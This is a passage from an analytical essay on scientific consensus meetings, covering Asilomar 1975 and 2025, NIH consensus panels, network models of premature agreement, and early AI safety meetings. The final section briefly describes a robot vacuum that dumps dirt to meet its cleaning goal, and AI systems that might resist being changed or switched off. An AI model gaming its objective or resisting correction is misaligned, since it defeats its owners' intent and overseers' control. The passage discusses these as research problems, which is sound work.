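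The guidelines affected what scientists worked on as well as how they worked. They graded weakened bacteria by how reliably they died outside the laboratory. Under the principle agreed at Asilomar, better biological containment could justify less elaborate buildings, so a laboratory that could not afford air locks had a reason to develop or obtain safer bacteria. Considerable research on these bacteria followed. Other scientists studied whether the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become a dangerous germ. A meeting at Falmouth in 1977 concluded that this was not a serious hazard, and NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978. Novick's group had brought similar calculations to Asilomar, but participants had too little time to absorb them.

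Some regulation would surely have followed without the meeting. A British government working party on the same risks had reported a month earlier, and the National Cancer Institute already graded work with tumour viruses into three levels. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) emphasises the European Molecular Biology Organization's part in guidelines on both continents. Asilomar probably sped up regulation and added a classification that many of the people subject to it had helped to write.

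### What the scope rule left out

The agreement covered laboratory accidents. Baltimore opened the meeting by telling participants that it would not deal with whether anyone should do the research, or with how to prevent its use in biological warfare. The organisers also played down the benefits of the research, so these limits on discussion restricted its supporters as well as its critics.

The rule was looser for ethics than for weapons. The programme listed "ethical and legal concerns" as one of its five subjects, but the lawyers who covered it spoke mainly about liability, regulation and the public's role. The invitations narrowed the discussion further. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the activist group Science for the People. When he could not come, they turned down the younger colleague he suggested, saying they wanted senior scientists,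 not representatives of organisations. Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had more say. Participants received copies on the third morning, but the organisers set aside no time to discuss it.

The organisers regarded biological weapons as a problem that governments had largely solved, because many countries had signed a treaty banning them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the treaty came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. But the Soviet Union, which had signed it, had recently begun a large secret weapons programme. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the programme. Five Soviet scientists are on the list of participants, and at the end of the meeting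 one of them described the scientific community as still undivided in a politically divided world. A session on weapons would probably not have exposed the programme, but it might have made biologists less inclined to think of the dangers of their work only as accidents.

The participants also did not know that Stanford and the University of California had applied in 1974 for a patent on the technique Cohen and Boyer had developed. Berg found out a few weeks before the meeting and, according to Cobb, was horrified. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) explains that he kept quiet because people might have concluded that the scientists would accept any rules that ended the pause and let them profit, and because the news would probably have wrecked the meeting.

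The silence about the patent is harder to defend than the silence about weapons. Organisers can reasonably leave some subjects out of a meeting, but the patent was relevant to the subject they had chosen, because it gave two universities a financial interest in the outcome. The other participants were entitled to know about it, even though Cohen's vote against the statement hardly fits the suspicion that the meeting was a way to get rich.

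### Was the question too narrow?

Critics argue that the scope rule turned a political question about who should control a powerful technology into a technical one that only biologists could answer. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". Robert Sinsheimer, a participant who later convened the Santa Cruz workshop on the human genome, complained in the year of the meeting that nobody had explicitly considered where the research might lead, including the genetic engineering of humans (reprinted in Inf'OGM, 2025).

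Susan Wright, a historian of the period, goes further in comments published in Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again*. She argues that the meeting was designed to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses from the meeting. GMWatch and Biosafety Now both campaign on these issues, but the dates fit part of her argument, since the 1974 letter had already named NIH as the body to write the guidelines. On who should regulate the research, the meeting mostly recorded a choice its organisers had made beforehand.

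Berg's own recollection supports the critics' account of the motive. In a passage cited in *Trust in Science*, he wrote that scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

The rule may also have affected what people outside the field discussed. In the early 1970s Americans were debating whether scientists should ever alter human nature. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, finds that between about 1975 and 1977 the argument moved to regulation and the accidental release of germs. Asilomar probably contributed, because the press reported it widely. It cannot have been the only cause, since towns with research laboratories were also deciding whether to allow the work nearby, and their residents worried about leaks.

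Defenders of the format reply that a meeting can settle a narrow question. Molecular biologists were able to decide in four days which experiments needed an air lock. If they had also tried to decide whether humanity should redesign itself, they would have failed, and the pause would probably have stayed in place with no rules to replace it. *Pathogen Security* credits the scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation and producing guidelines that NIH could easily update and that institutions without government money also adopted. Even *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025), which criticizes the meeting's omissions, notes that its safety protocols are still in force in the United States and have influenced rules worldwide.

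The wider questions persisted. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings and imposed its own requirements on top of the NIH guidelines. These disputes were bitter, but Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules in the Boston area eventually enabled the biotechnology industry there. If so, Berg and his colleagues overestimated the danger of involving the public.

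Fredrickson insists that people should judge the meeting by what its participants could have known, which rules out citing either the absence of a later disaster or the later benefits. By that standard, the participants probably had to keep the question narrow to agree on any statement at all. The trouble came from how people later interpreted the meeting. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the lasting legacy of Asilomar is its model of scientists governing themselves, more than any particular rule. The meeting only weakly supports that model, because its participants never debated whether scientists should be in charge.

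### Five themes and no scope rule

Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, organised the 2025 meeting, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", with the Science History Institute. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that Campos described three rival memories of the 1975 meeting in his welcome address. Some people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless interruption of good research, and others as an elitist attempt to escape regulation.

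The format was a response to the last group. About 300 people came from 25 countries, twice as many as in 1975. They included social scientists, policymakers, artists, members of Indigenous groups, and campaigners for and against genetically modified crops. About 60 were younger researchers with their own organisers and sessions. The participants divided their time among five themes:

- research on dangerous germs, and biological weapons;
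- AI in biotechnology;
- synthetic cells, including "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules;
- the release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory;
- the public's part in developing and controlling biotechnology.

People could move between parallel sessions, and regular meetings of everyone reported on progress.

The 2025 meeting had no scope rule like the one in 1975, and it gave weapons a prominent place, yet some important subjects still got almost no discussion. Cobb, who attended, lists three: genetic changes to human embryos; experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them; and *gene drives*, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. The organisers had drawn attention to the virus experiments, and critics of gene drives were present. Dropping a scope rule allows participants to raise a subject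 but does not ensure that anyone will. Running five themes side by side also makes it hard to notice what is missing.

The organisers of the 2025 meeting drew up a broader guest list, but they still chose the participants, and some critics were not satisfied. While the meeting was under way, 49 organisations and 41 individuals signed an open statement disputing the democratic legitimacy of any policy proposals the meeting might produce. GMWatch (2025), one of the signatories, published the statement. Kosmehl (2025), a campaigner who attended as one of the younger participants with the help of a grant, called the event "exclusive".

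### Twenty-seven entreaties

The participants soon found that they could not agree on one statement, or even on one for each theme. Instead, groups of them wrote outlines, which they revised online for about three months. They called the results "entreaties", meaning earnest requests for consideration, so that people could sign without accepting every word. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* gives the endorsement threshold as 10% of attendees, or about 30 people. Rice published the 27 entreaties that met it.

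This threshold works differently from a majority vote. Suppose that 40 of 300 people want to ban an experiment, 40 want to permit it and the rest have no opinion. Both groups can publish under a 10% rule, but neither could under a majority rule. Meeting the threshold therefore shows that an entreaty has some support, but not how many people oppose it. The threshold was also easy to meet. Twenty-seven texts with 30 names each need 810 endorsements, fewer than three per person, and the authors' own names counted. Cobb puts the number of outlines at nearly 30, so few can have failed.

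This format lets participants disagree openly. For instance, two entreaties on using biotechnology in conservation set out the arguments on each side. But even a 10% rule protects only fairly large minorities. About 134 people other than journalists attended in 1975, so under that rule dissenters would have needed 13 or 14 names to publish their own text, and only four or five people voted against the statement.

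The entreaties vary widely. The most detailed one is about AI and biotechnology. Its proposals include "data access levels" for AI models, which would restrict access according to risk, as laboratories do with dangerous germs. Another condemns biological weapons. *On Trust* (Kong, 2025) begins with the hopes and uncertainties that participants brought with them. For *A Statement of Shared Stewardship*, Lee, Chen and Kong (2025) made a video with colleagues from the sessions on Indigenous biotechnologies.

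In August 2026 Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis of all 27 entreaties from the 2025 meeting in *Trends in Biotechnology*. They sorted them into six groups: regulation, governance, release, data, research and community. Nerlich, who discusses their article in Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, finds that Chemla and Voigt work hard to reconcile positions that do not obviously agree, without forcing a consensus. In 1975 the drafting committee did this kind of sorting overnight. This time it came more than a year after the entreaties, and two people cannot speak for the 300 who attended.

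Nerlich objects mainly to the entreaty as a form. She uses a distinction from the philosophy of language between a *commissive*, which commits the speaker to do something, and a *directive*, which tries to get somebody else to do it. In 1975, she argues, the scientists committed themselves not to proceed without containment, and NIH could turn that promise into official rules. An entreaty asks other people to act and does not commit its signatories to anything, so a regulator has no promise to turn into rules.

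She is right that the 2025 texts ask less of their signatories, but whether a text is phrased as a promise or a request probably matters less than she suggests. Much of the 1975 statement was also a request. Berg and colleagues urged individual scientists to use their proposals as a guide until governments had written their own codes. NIH needed the list matching experiments to precautions, which it could have adopted just as well from a petition. Similarly, a regulator could adopt the data access levels if someone worked out which models belong at each level. A text about trust gives a regulator much less to use, however it is phrased.

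### What else had changed

The two formats differed in many ways at once:

| | 1975 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How to do one kind of experiment safely | Five themes across biotechnology |
| Participants | About 150, mostly molecular biologists | About 300, from many occupations |
| Drafting | Five organisers, overnight and again afterwards | Groups of participants, over three months |
| Support required | No fixed share; a large majority by show of hands | 10% of attendees |
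| Output | One statement | 27 entreaties |

The 2025 meeting produced 27 texts under a 10% threshold, while the 1975 meeting produced one by a vote of the whole meeting. The choice of rule seems to have been largely a result of how much participants agreed. Participants in 2025 turned to separate texts after they found that they could not agree, and a majority rule might have left them with nothing to publish, or with something very vague.

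The circumstances of the two meetings were also very different. Many of the people voting in 1975 could not do the experiments they wanted until they had agreed on rules, and the lawyers had just told them what might happen if they failed to agree. Nobody in 2025 had paused a whole line of research to wait for the result. Only a handful of laboratories could do the disputed work in 1975, and NIH paid for much of it. By 2025, engineered bacteria were in use on millions of acres of American farmland, and the companies and governments involved had no single funder in common. American scientists also faced deep funding cuts, which Cobb describes as a constant background worry at the 2025 meeting.

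A closer comparison would be a meeting that put a single, urgent question to a group as broad as the one in 2025. Mirror life might be a suitable topic, because nobody has yet built a mirror organism and few people have a financial stake in the answer. In June 2025 Campos attended a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris solely on the risks of mirror life.

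## Medical consensus panels and the risk of agreeing too early

Each Asilomar meeting happened only once, so nobody knows how well its format would have worked for other questions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), by contrast, used one format for decades. Donald Fredrickson, the director who issued the recombinant DNA guidelines, thought that medical researchers should help judge new treatments and tests. Under him, the NIH began holding *consensus development conferences*, at which a panel heard evidence on a medical question and wrote a consensus statement within three days. The programme ran from 1977 to 2013 and produced more than 160 statements, according to the NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *Consensus Development Program*. *Making Medical Knowledge* (Fins, 2016), a review of the philosopher Miriam Solomon's book of the same name, recounts that Congress had worried that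 discoveries made with federal money were not reaching patients.

### A verdict in three days

Each conference resembled a trial, with expert speakers as the witnesses and the panel as the jury. Jacoby (1993), in *Consensus Development at NIH*, traces the format to the idea of a "science court", in which neutral judges would rule on scientific disputes. Baratz, in *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program*, describes the usual sequence in the late 1980s:

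1. A planning committee of NIH staff and outside experts prepared the conference, usually over 12 to 15 months. It wrote four to six questions and recommended the speakers and the panel.
2. NIH staff searched the literature to check that nobody on the panel had published a position on the topic. They left out federal employees and looked for a mixture of researchers, doctors, statisticians and members of the public.
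3. Some months ahead, the chair divided the panel into small groups, and each group outlined an answer to one question.
4. For a day and a half the speakers presented evidence in public. An audience of between 200 and 1,100 people could question them.
5. The panel wrote its statement in private, sometimes working into the early hours of the third day.
6. That morning the chair read the draft aloud and the audience commented. The panel then revised it and met the press in the afternoon.

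In the programme's later years, the final text came out about six weeks later, but according to NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program*, the panel could not substantively change its findings in that time. This was stricter than at Asilomar, where the organisers redrafted the statement after the vote.

Some early NIH panels had equal numbers of advocates on each side. NIH moved away from this format because the discussions tended to turn into unproductive arguments. Neutral panelists have less at stake, but people who have never published a view on a treatment have often done little work on it, so they depend heavily on what the speakers choose to tell them.

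The neutrality rule also applied only to the panel. Baratz cites one evaluation that found the questions tended to reflect the concerns of NIH staff, and another that found the speakers and panellists were often the staff's acquaintances. Critics complained that panels were stacked in favour of existing practice. Other kinds of consensus statement still draw this complaint. *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* defines panel stacking as choosing members who lean towards one position, whether because of money or strong advocacy.

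*SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes the consensus statements as requiring 100% agreement, though a few, including one on cervical cancer screening in 1980, recorded dissent. Unanimity gives each member a veto, and when a panel is working late at night, the easiest way to satisfy a doubter is to weaken the wording. An early critic feared that the programme would produce "bland generalities". Other researchers recommended choosing a threshold in advance, such as a fixed share of the votes, or dropping any point that a certain share of the panel strongly opposed.

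### Did doctors change what they did?

*Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment* (Kanouse, Brook and colleagues, 1989) presents the main findings of an evaluation of the programme's early years by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The evaluation covered what doctors knew, thought and did. To assess what they did, researchers reviewed the medical records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington State. They compared the two years before each conference with a period of 13 to 24 months after it, to see whether care had moved towards 12 recommendations from four panels, on subjects such as breast cancer surgery and caesarean births.

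The conferences mostly failed to change practice, although news of them reached a fair number of the intended doctors. In a comparison over time, an existing trend can look like an effect, but that is a bigger problem for studies that find a change than for one that finds very little. The records come from one state and cover four of the programme's first conferences, so later panels may have done better.

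A conference's topic seems to have affected whether it reached doctors. Kanouse and colleagues thought the 1980 conference on caesarean births succeeded in reaching them because doctors already saw the practice as a problem. They advised NIH to check whether doctors were already doing what a panel was likely to recommend before choosing a topic. A separate analysis of 24 consensus statements recommended that they include more practical detail about which patients should get which treatment.

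The statements were also not binding. NIH could make its recombinant DNA guidelines a condition of funding, but it described its consensus statements as independent reports, not agency policy. Doctors who disagreed with a statement, or had never heard of it, could carry on as before.

### Meeting after the matter was settled

Solomon argues that the conferences rarely resolved controversies because the experts had usually agreed beforehand. One of her main examples is a 1994 conference on stomach and duodenal ulcers. By then, clinical trials had shown that antibiotics could treat ulcers in patients infected with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, and leading researchers and many prominent clinicians had accepted the result. She also quotes John Ferguson, the programme's longtime director, who wrote in 1993 that organisers often knew the likely outcome and used the conference to inform the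 profession.

From the late 1990s, NIH staff gave consensus panels a systematic report on the evidence before they met. Wilde's review of Solomon's book *Making Medical Knowledge* explains that Solomon thinks these reports largely determined the panels' conclusions. She regards the consensus conferences as rituals that communicated existing results with authority. NIH's rules partly support her, because it normally held a consensus conference only when the body of evidence was strong and used a different kind of meeting when it was weaker.

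If Solomon is right, most of the panels recorded agreement that already existed. That reduces the danger of agreeing too early, but it makes the poor results in Washington State more damaging, because the panels' remaining purpose was to inform doctors.

In *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, Kosolosky and Van Bouwel object that Solomon's 2007 version of the argument examines only two of more than 157 conferences in detail, without explaining why they are typical. They also ask why an NIH conference in 1977 and a Danish one in 1983 reached different conclusions about breast cancer screening if the evidence was already conclusive. Solomon answers that countries differ in resources and values. The two conferences were also six years apart, so the comparison proves little either way.

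A better reply is that the panels did add something. The ulcer panel confirmed the use of antibiotics, but also warned that overusing them could increase drug resistance, and that nobody had established whether they helped infected patients with indigestion but no ulcer. Wilde makes a related point about trials in general. A report may show that a blood pressure drug worked in trial participants, while experts still disagree about whether it will work in a different population. A panel can usefully discuss that question, although Solomon thinks the specialists who wrote the report would do it better.

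NIH retired the programme in 2013. It explained that few other organisations had reviewed medical evidence in 1977, whereas many now did.

### Meeting before it was settled

In 1980 the responsible NIH institute called liver transplants still largely experimental. News coverage of sick children and pressure from Congress nevertheless led NIH to hold a conference on them in June 1983. The panel concluded that transplants deserved wider use. Its questions were purely technical, although everyone involved had reason to know that insurers would be unlikely to pay for an "experimental" operation. The sociologists Gerald Markle and Daryl Chubin, who studied the conference, concluded that the question of payment affected the panel's statement without anyone discussing it openly.

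Only five of the 84 questions the programme put to 12 panels between 1980 and 1982 were about economics, law or ethics. The planners of a conference on Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous childhood illness, also left out a scientific question. They did not ask whether aspirin contributed to the illness, because they thought this could not yet be answered scientifically. Audience members and some panellists objected, and a short section on aspirin was added to the statement. Within a year another federal agency had taken a fairly definite position on the link. The public session allowed people to raise the most important question, which a closed meeting with the same scope rule might well have missed.

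The most disputed statement came from a 1984 conference on cholesterol. The panel recommended that all Americans over the age of two eat less fat and cholesterol. Much of the support for this advice came from a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in men at high risk. The trial found 19% fewer heart attacks and heart disease deaths among those who took the drug, but hardly fewer deaths overall. Critics objected to basing dietary advice for healthy women and children on a drug trial in high-risk men. One of them, Michael Oliver, blamed a biased panel, too little time and the attempt to force agreement on a controversial subject.

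The panel may have agreed early and still been right about cholesterol, since later trials of statins, a more effective class of drugs, supported lowering it in people at risk. Those trials did not test the dietary advice for everyone else.

Oliver suggested giving a small group two years to review the evidence. The NIH's child health institute already used a slower version of the format. Its panels began work 12 to 18 months before each conference and circulated a draft report for comment, so critics had already read the text when it was tested at the conference. These conferences cost about $275,000 each, much more than the ordinary kind.

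Another remedy is to change what members agree to. John Beatty and Alfred Moore propose asking members to agree only that the discussion was good enough for a statement to stand as the group's position. The group could then report the minority's view openly. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel, who discuss the proposal, doubt that a determined minority would agree even to that.

### An unlucky start

A group can also agree too early without a deadline or a statement, because its members learn quickly from one another. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, models this with researchers who choose between two medical treatments. They all understand the old one, so using it teaches them nothing. The new one may be better or worse, and they can find out only by trying it.

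In Zollman's example, four researchers start with different beliefs about the probability that the new treatment is better. Each uses the treatment they think is more likely to be better, so only two of them, C and D, try the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but C and D both get discouraging results. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

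The researchers update their beliefs with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if better ÷ chance of the result if worse)*

D starts with a probability of 0.66, or odds of 0.66 ÷ 0.34 = 1.94. Each discouraging result multiplies the odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. Two of them lower the odds to 0.86, a probability of 0.46, so D gives up on the new treatment. After only one, the odds would have been 1.29 and the probability 0.56, and D would have continued.

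| Researcher | Starting belief | Treatment used | Everyone shares results | C and D do not see each other's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When everyone shares results, all four researchers end up below 0.5. Nobody tries the new treatment again, so no further evidence can correct the mistake. The chance of two such results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. None of them has reasoned badly, and each has used all the evidence available.

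The last column is for a ring in which A and B each see the results of both C and D, while C and D see only those of A and B. Only D keeps using the new treatment, because D did not see the discouraging first result, and this allows the ring to recover. If D's next three results are each as encouraging as the first was discouraging, B's belief rises to 0.59 and B starts using the new treatment. C then sees B's results, and one encouraging result is enough for C to return to the treatment as well.

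Sharing results helps just as much when the luck is good. C and D had a 36% chance of both obtaining encouraging results. If they had, even A would have risen to 0.53, and all four would have adopted the better treatment after one round.

### Speed against accuracy

To see which effect is larger, Zollman ran thousands of simulations with random starting beliefs. The old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, though the researchers know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, everyone treats 1,000 patients with the treatment they prefer. For this version, Bayes' rule becomes

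*new odds = old odds × (0.501 ÷ 0.499)^(successes − failures)*

The difference between the treatments is so small that the results of nearly half of all rounds favor the worse one. If a researcher is 52% confident in the new treatment and sees it work for 480 out of 1,000 patients, their confidence drops to 48% and they abandon it.

A run ends when all the researchers have gone back to the old treatment or all are more than 99.99% sure the new one is better. A fully connected group of ten researchers finds the better treatment in about 89% of runs. A ring of ten, in which each researcher sees only two neighbours' results, finds it in about 97% but takes much longer.

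Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six researchers. Among the networks of six, the share of possible links that were present predicted accuracy better than any other common measure. Four of the five most accurate networks had so few links that removing any one of them would have split the group in two, while the five fastest had all or nearly all of their possible links. A comparison network in which one researcher was connected to everybody did worse than the ring because it had more links. Its central figure was not the cause, since inequality in the number of links did not predict accuracy when Zollman compared all the networks.

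### A narrow range of cases

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of parameter values and found that the ring's advantage usually disappears. For ten researchers with 1,000 patients each, the gap in accuracy is under two percentage points when the new treatment works 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5% upwards, because the better treatment is then obvious enough for any network to find.

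Larger groups also have less to gain from the ring, because they collect so much evidence that a few unlucky results hardly matter. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, the ring succeeded every time and the fully connected group succeeded 99.12% of the time, but the ring needed an average of 1,977 rounds and the fully connected group needed 20. Few people would wait that much longer to avoid a mistake that happens in less than 1% of runs.

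The ring helps most with few researchers, little data per round and treatments that are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that this narrow range of conditions should make people less confident that the effect is common in real science. But the conditions sound a lot like those in a new field, such as alignment research, where a few dozen people compare methods that nobody can yet measure well. The effect may therefore matter more in such fields than in medicine or physics.

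In the original simulations, choosing the wrong treatment loses one success in every 1,000 patients. Errors in the model are likely mainly when the treatments are almost equally effective, so most of them do little harm. They would do much harm only if the neglected treatment had more room to improve than the popular one, a possibility the model leaves out because its success rates never change.

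There are also better ways to prevent the mistake than hiding data. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest requiring more evidence before anyone rejects a theory, or having some stubborn researchers keep testing an unpopular one. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, people sometimes try the option they think is worse, and more links help once people do this often enough. More links also help in a model where some members are biased and try to win over the rest. Zollman (2025) himself now writes that the structure of a network has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe.

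Zollman's model does not apply directly to meetings. A conference connects everyone for a few days, but most researchers can read each other's results online all year, so cancelling it would hardly reduce a field to a ring network, in which each researcher sees only two neighbours' results. The people in the model also share only data, whereas researchers at a meeting share opinions, judge each other's reputations and notice which approaches get the best slots on the programme. Zollman (2012), in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, uses two other models to examine whether bringing disagreeing people together leads them towards the truth, and finds that more contact helps only sometimes.

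### Groups of real people

Experiments with volunteers have given mixed results. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Winter Mason and two colleagues in which less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, found the opposite in 256 online experiments. Groups of 16 people searched a map for hidden oil in a game, and each player could see where a few others had drilled and how much they had earned. Earnings had one large peak that was hard to find and smaller ones where a group could get stuck, which should have favoured slow communication. The groups in which information could spread quickly still earned more.

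This is evidence against a general rule that scientists should communicate less, but it tests something different from Zollman's model. Every player had exactly three neighbours. The "well-connected" groups had shorter routes between people, not more links, so news reached everyone in fewer steps. Each place on the map also kept the same value throughout the game, so nobody could reject the best place because of an unlucky trial. Players could still settle too early on a mediocre spot, but those in the faster networks apparently kept exploring enough to avoid it. The players also took part for only a few minutes and had no careers or grants tied to the places they had already drilled.

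### The same people confirming one another

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) collected 51,292 published claims about how a drug or other chemical affects the activity of a gene, and checked them against a large programme of automated experiments. Claims from a single paper held up 19% more often than chance would predict, and claims from several papers 45.5% more often, so repetition was some evidence that a claim was right.

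Among 2,493 claims with at least two published findings, those that separate teams had reached by different methods held up better. The less reliable claims tended to come from centralised communities, in which the same authors appear on many of the papers and use similar methods. If one laboratory publishes five papers using a faulty technique, all five can be wrong for the same reason, and a panel that counts papers will treat them as five independent pieces of evidence.

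The study measured shared authors and methods but did not record who attended which meetings. Meetings could make a community more centralised by bringing its teams together, or less so by introducing people to new partners. The cancelled political science conference gave weak evidence that they make it less centralised. The pattern may not be causal, because a difficult type of experiment might attract a few specialised laboratories and also be hard to reproduce. A claim that fails in an automated test on one kind of cell may still be true in another. The study has a fairly narrow practical use for the organiser of a consensus panel, who can check how many independent teams wrote the papers supporting a claim before considering how many papers there are.

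### After a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) comes closer to measuring a change of agenda. It compares the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. This is a natural experiment, since the date of a death usually has little to do with the state of the research.

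After a leading scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the subfield, while other researchers published about 8% more. Many of these researchers were new to the subfield, they drew on different earlier research, and a disproportionate number of their papers became highly cited. Outsiders evidently had something useful to contribute but held back while the scientist was alive. Fewer of them entered subfields where the remaining scientists were a close group or had influence over journals and grants.

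The deaths show that a dominant figure can keep a field insular, but not that the figure does so through meetings. An eminent scientist may decide who speaks at the main workshop, but may also review grant proposals, edit a journal or simply seem too formidable to challenge, and death ends all of these influences at once. A newcomer's high citation count also does not prove that the old approach was wrong, and a new field may need a famous advocate to attract any money. To isolate the effect of meetings, researchers could look for leading scientists who stopped running their field's main workshop but stayed active in research, and count how many outsiders published in the field before and after the change.

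## Puerto Rico 2015 and Asilomar 2017: two meetings on AI safety

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of leading AI researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. They concluded that the public worried too much about losing control of intelligent machines. In January 2015 a new non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, put similar questions to a much more mixed group in Puerto Rico. Within two weeks the organisers had a list of research problems and a promise of $10 million. The institute's 2017 meeting, at Asilomar, produced a consensus statement of 23 principles.

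### The AAAI panel

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. They split into three groups: one on the pace of AI and the loss of control, one on shorter-term problems, and one on ethics and law. After several months of emails and phone calls, they met at Asilomar in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, say they chose the site partly because the 1975 meeting was held there, and that they wanted a report as crisp as the biologists' report. But the biologists had met during a pause in fast-moving research, whereas AI researchers found their progress somewhat disappointing.

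The first group considered an *intelligence explosion*, in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves. Members were generally sceptical about this and about any large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling the public why such outcomes were unlikely and drawing attention to nearer-term problems. They still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

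In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Puerto Rico meeting, Selman recalled that the warnings about AI had come from outside AI research and had seemed too alarmist. The panel reviewed earlier writing on the subject, but its members did not include the best-known people giving the warnings, such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

The panel seems to have had little effect on research. Its members presented their findings at a large AI conference in July 2009 (IJCAI, 2009), but they had no money to give out and did not write a detailed list of problems for researchers to start on. The clearest result was another study, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which plans a new report every five years. Horvitz (2014) traces it back to the AAAI panel.

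Many AI researchers did become more concerned over the next five years. Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had finally begun to work.

### A mixed guest list in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 11 people on the scientific organising committee, including Horvitz, Selman, the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and all three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, paid for the meeting. The 79 participants included economists, lawyers and philosophers. At least five members of the AAAI panel came, as did Bostrom and several people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had been warning about superhuman AI for years.

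The organisers barred journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that people would speak candidly. This probably mattered most to the company founders, who might have found it awkward to discuss the dangers of their own work in public.

The meeting had four three-hour main sessions, each with a few short talks followed by a panel discussion. One session was about economics and another about law and ethics. The organisers divided the most contentious subject, human-level AI, between the other two. On Sunday morning participants discussed whether and when anyone would build it, with instructions in the programme to leave ethics and the consequences until the afternoon. This let them debate an engineering forecast before they had to say whether it frightened them. The afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had Selman, Bostrom, Tallinn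 and Elon Musk on its programme. On both full days, participants also had more than two hours after lunch for free time and small discussion groups on the beach.

### The letter, the research priorities and the gift

The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's institute at Oxford, reports that an open letter circulated at the conference. The letter called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial. More than 8,600 people had signed it by the end of the year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). It was easy to sign, because even someone who thought an intelligence explosion was nonsense could want AI systems to work properly, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many researchers were worried.

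The letter was based on a longer document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah, two of the conference's local organisers, contributed substantially to the first version, and participants commented on it. The Future of Humanity Institute lists one person's role at the conference as both "organizer" and "technical agenda author". The organisers evidently wrote much of the agenda and used the meeting to improve it and win support for it.

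Russell and colleagues covered economics, law and ethics, but their most detailed section was about computer science. They divided it into four problems:

- *verification*, or proving that a system meets its formal requirements;
- *validity*, or making sure that a system which meets them does not also do something unwanted;
- *security* against deliberate manipulation;
- *control*, or letting people correct a system once it is running.

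"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates validity with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. This meets the stated requirement but doesn't give the owner the clean floor they wanted.

Russell and colleagues then used the same four headings for much more capable systems. Under verification, they asked how to check a system that repeatedly modifies itself. Under validity, they suggested *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system works out what people want by watching what they do. Under control, they discussed *corrigible* systems, which do not resist being changed or switched off. This arrangement made the speculative problems look like harder versions of problems engineers already knew. It is a good example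 of Frickel and Gross's idea that movements frame their ideas to suit the people they want to recruit.

Few of the long-term problems were new. Russell and colleagues cited Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* half a dozen times in that section, along with several MIRI reports, including its research agenda.

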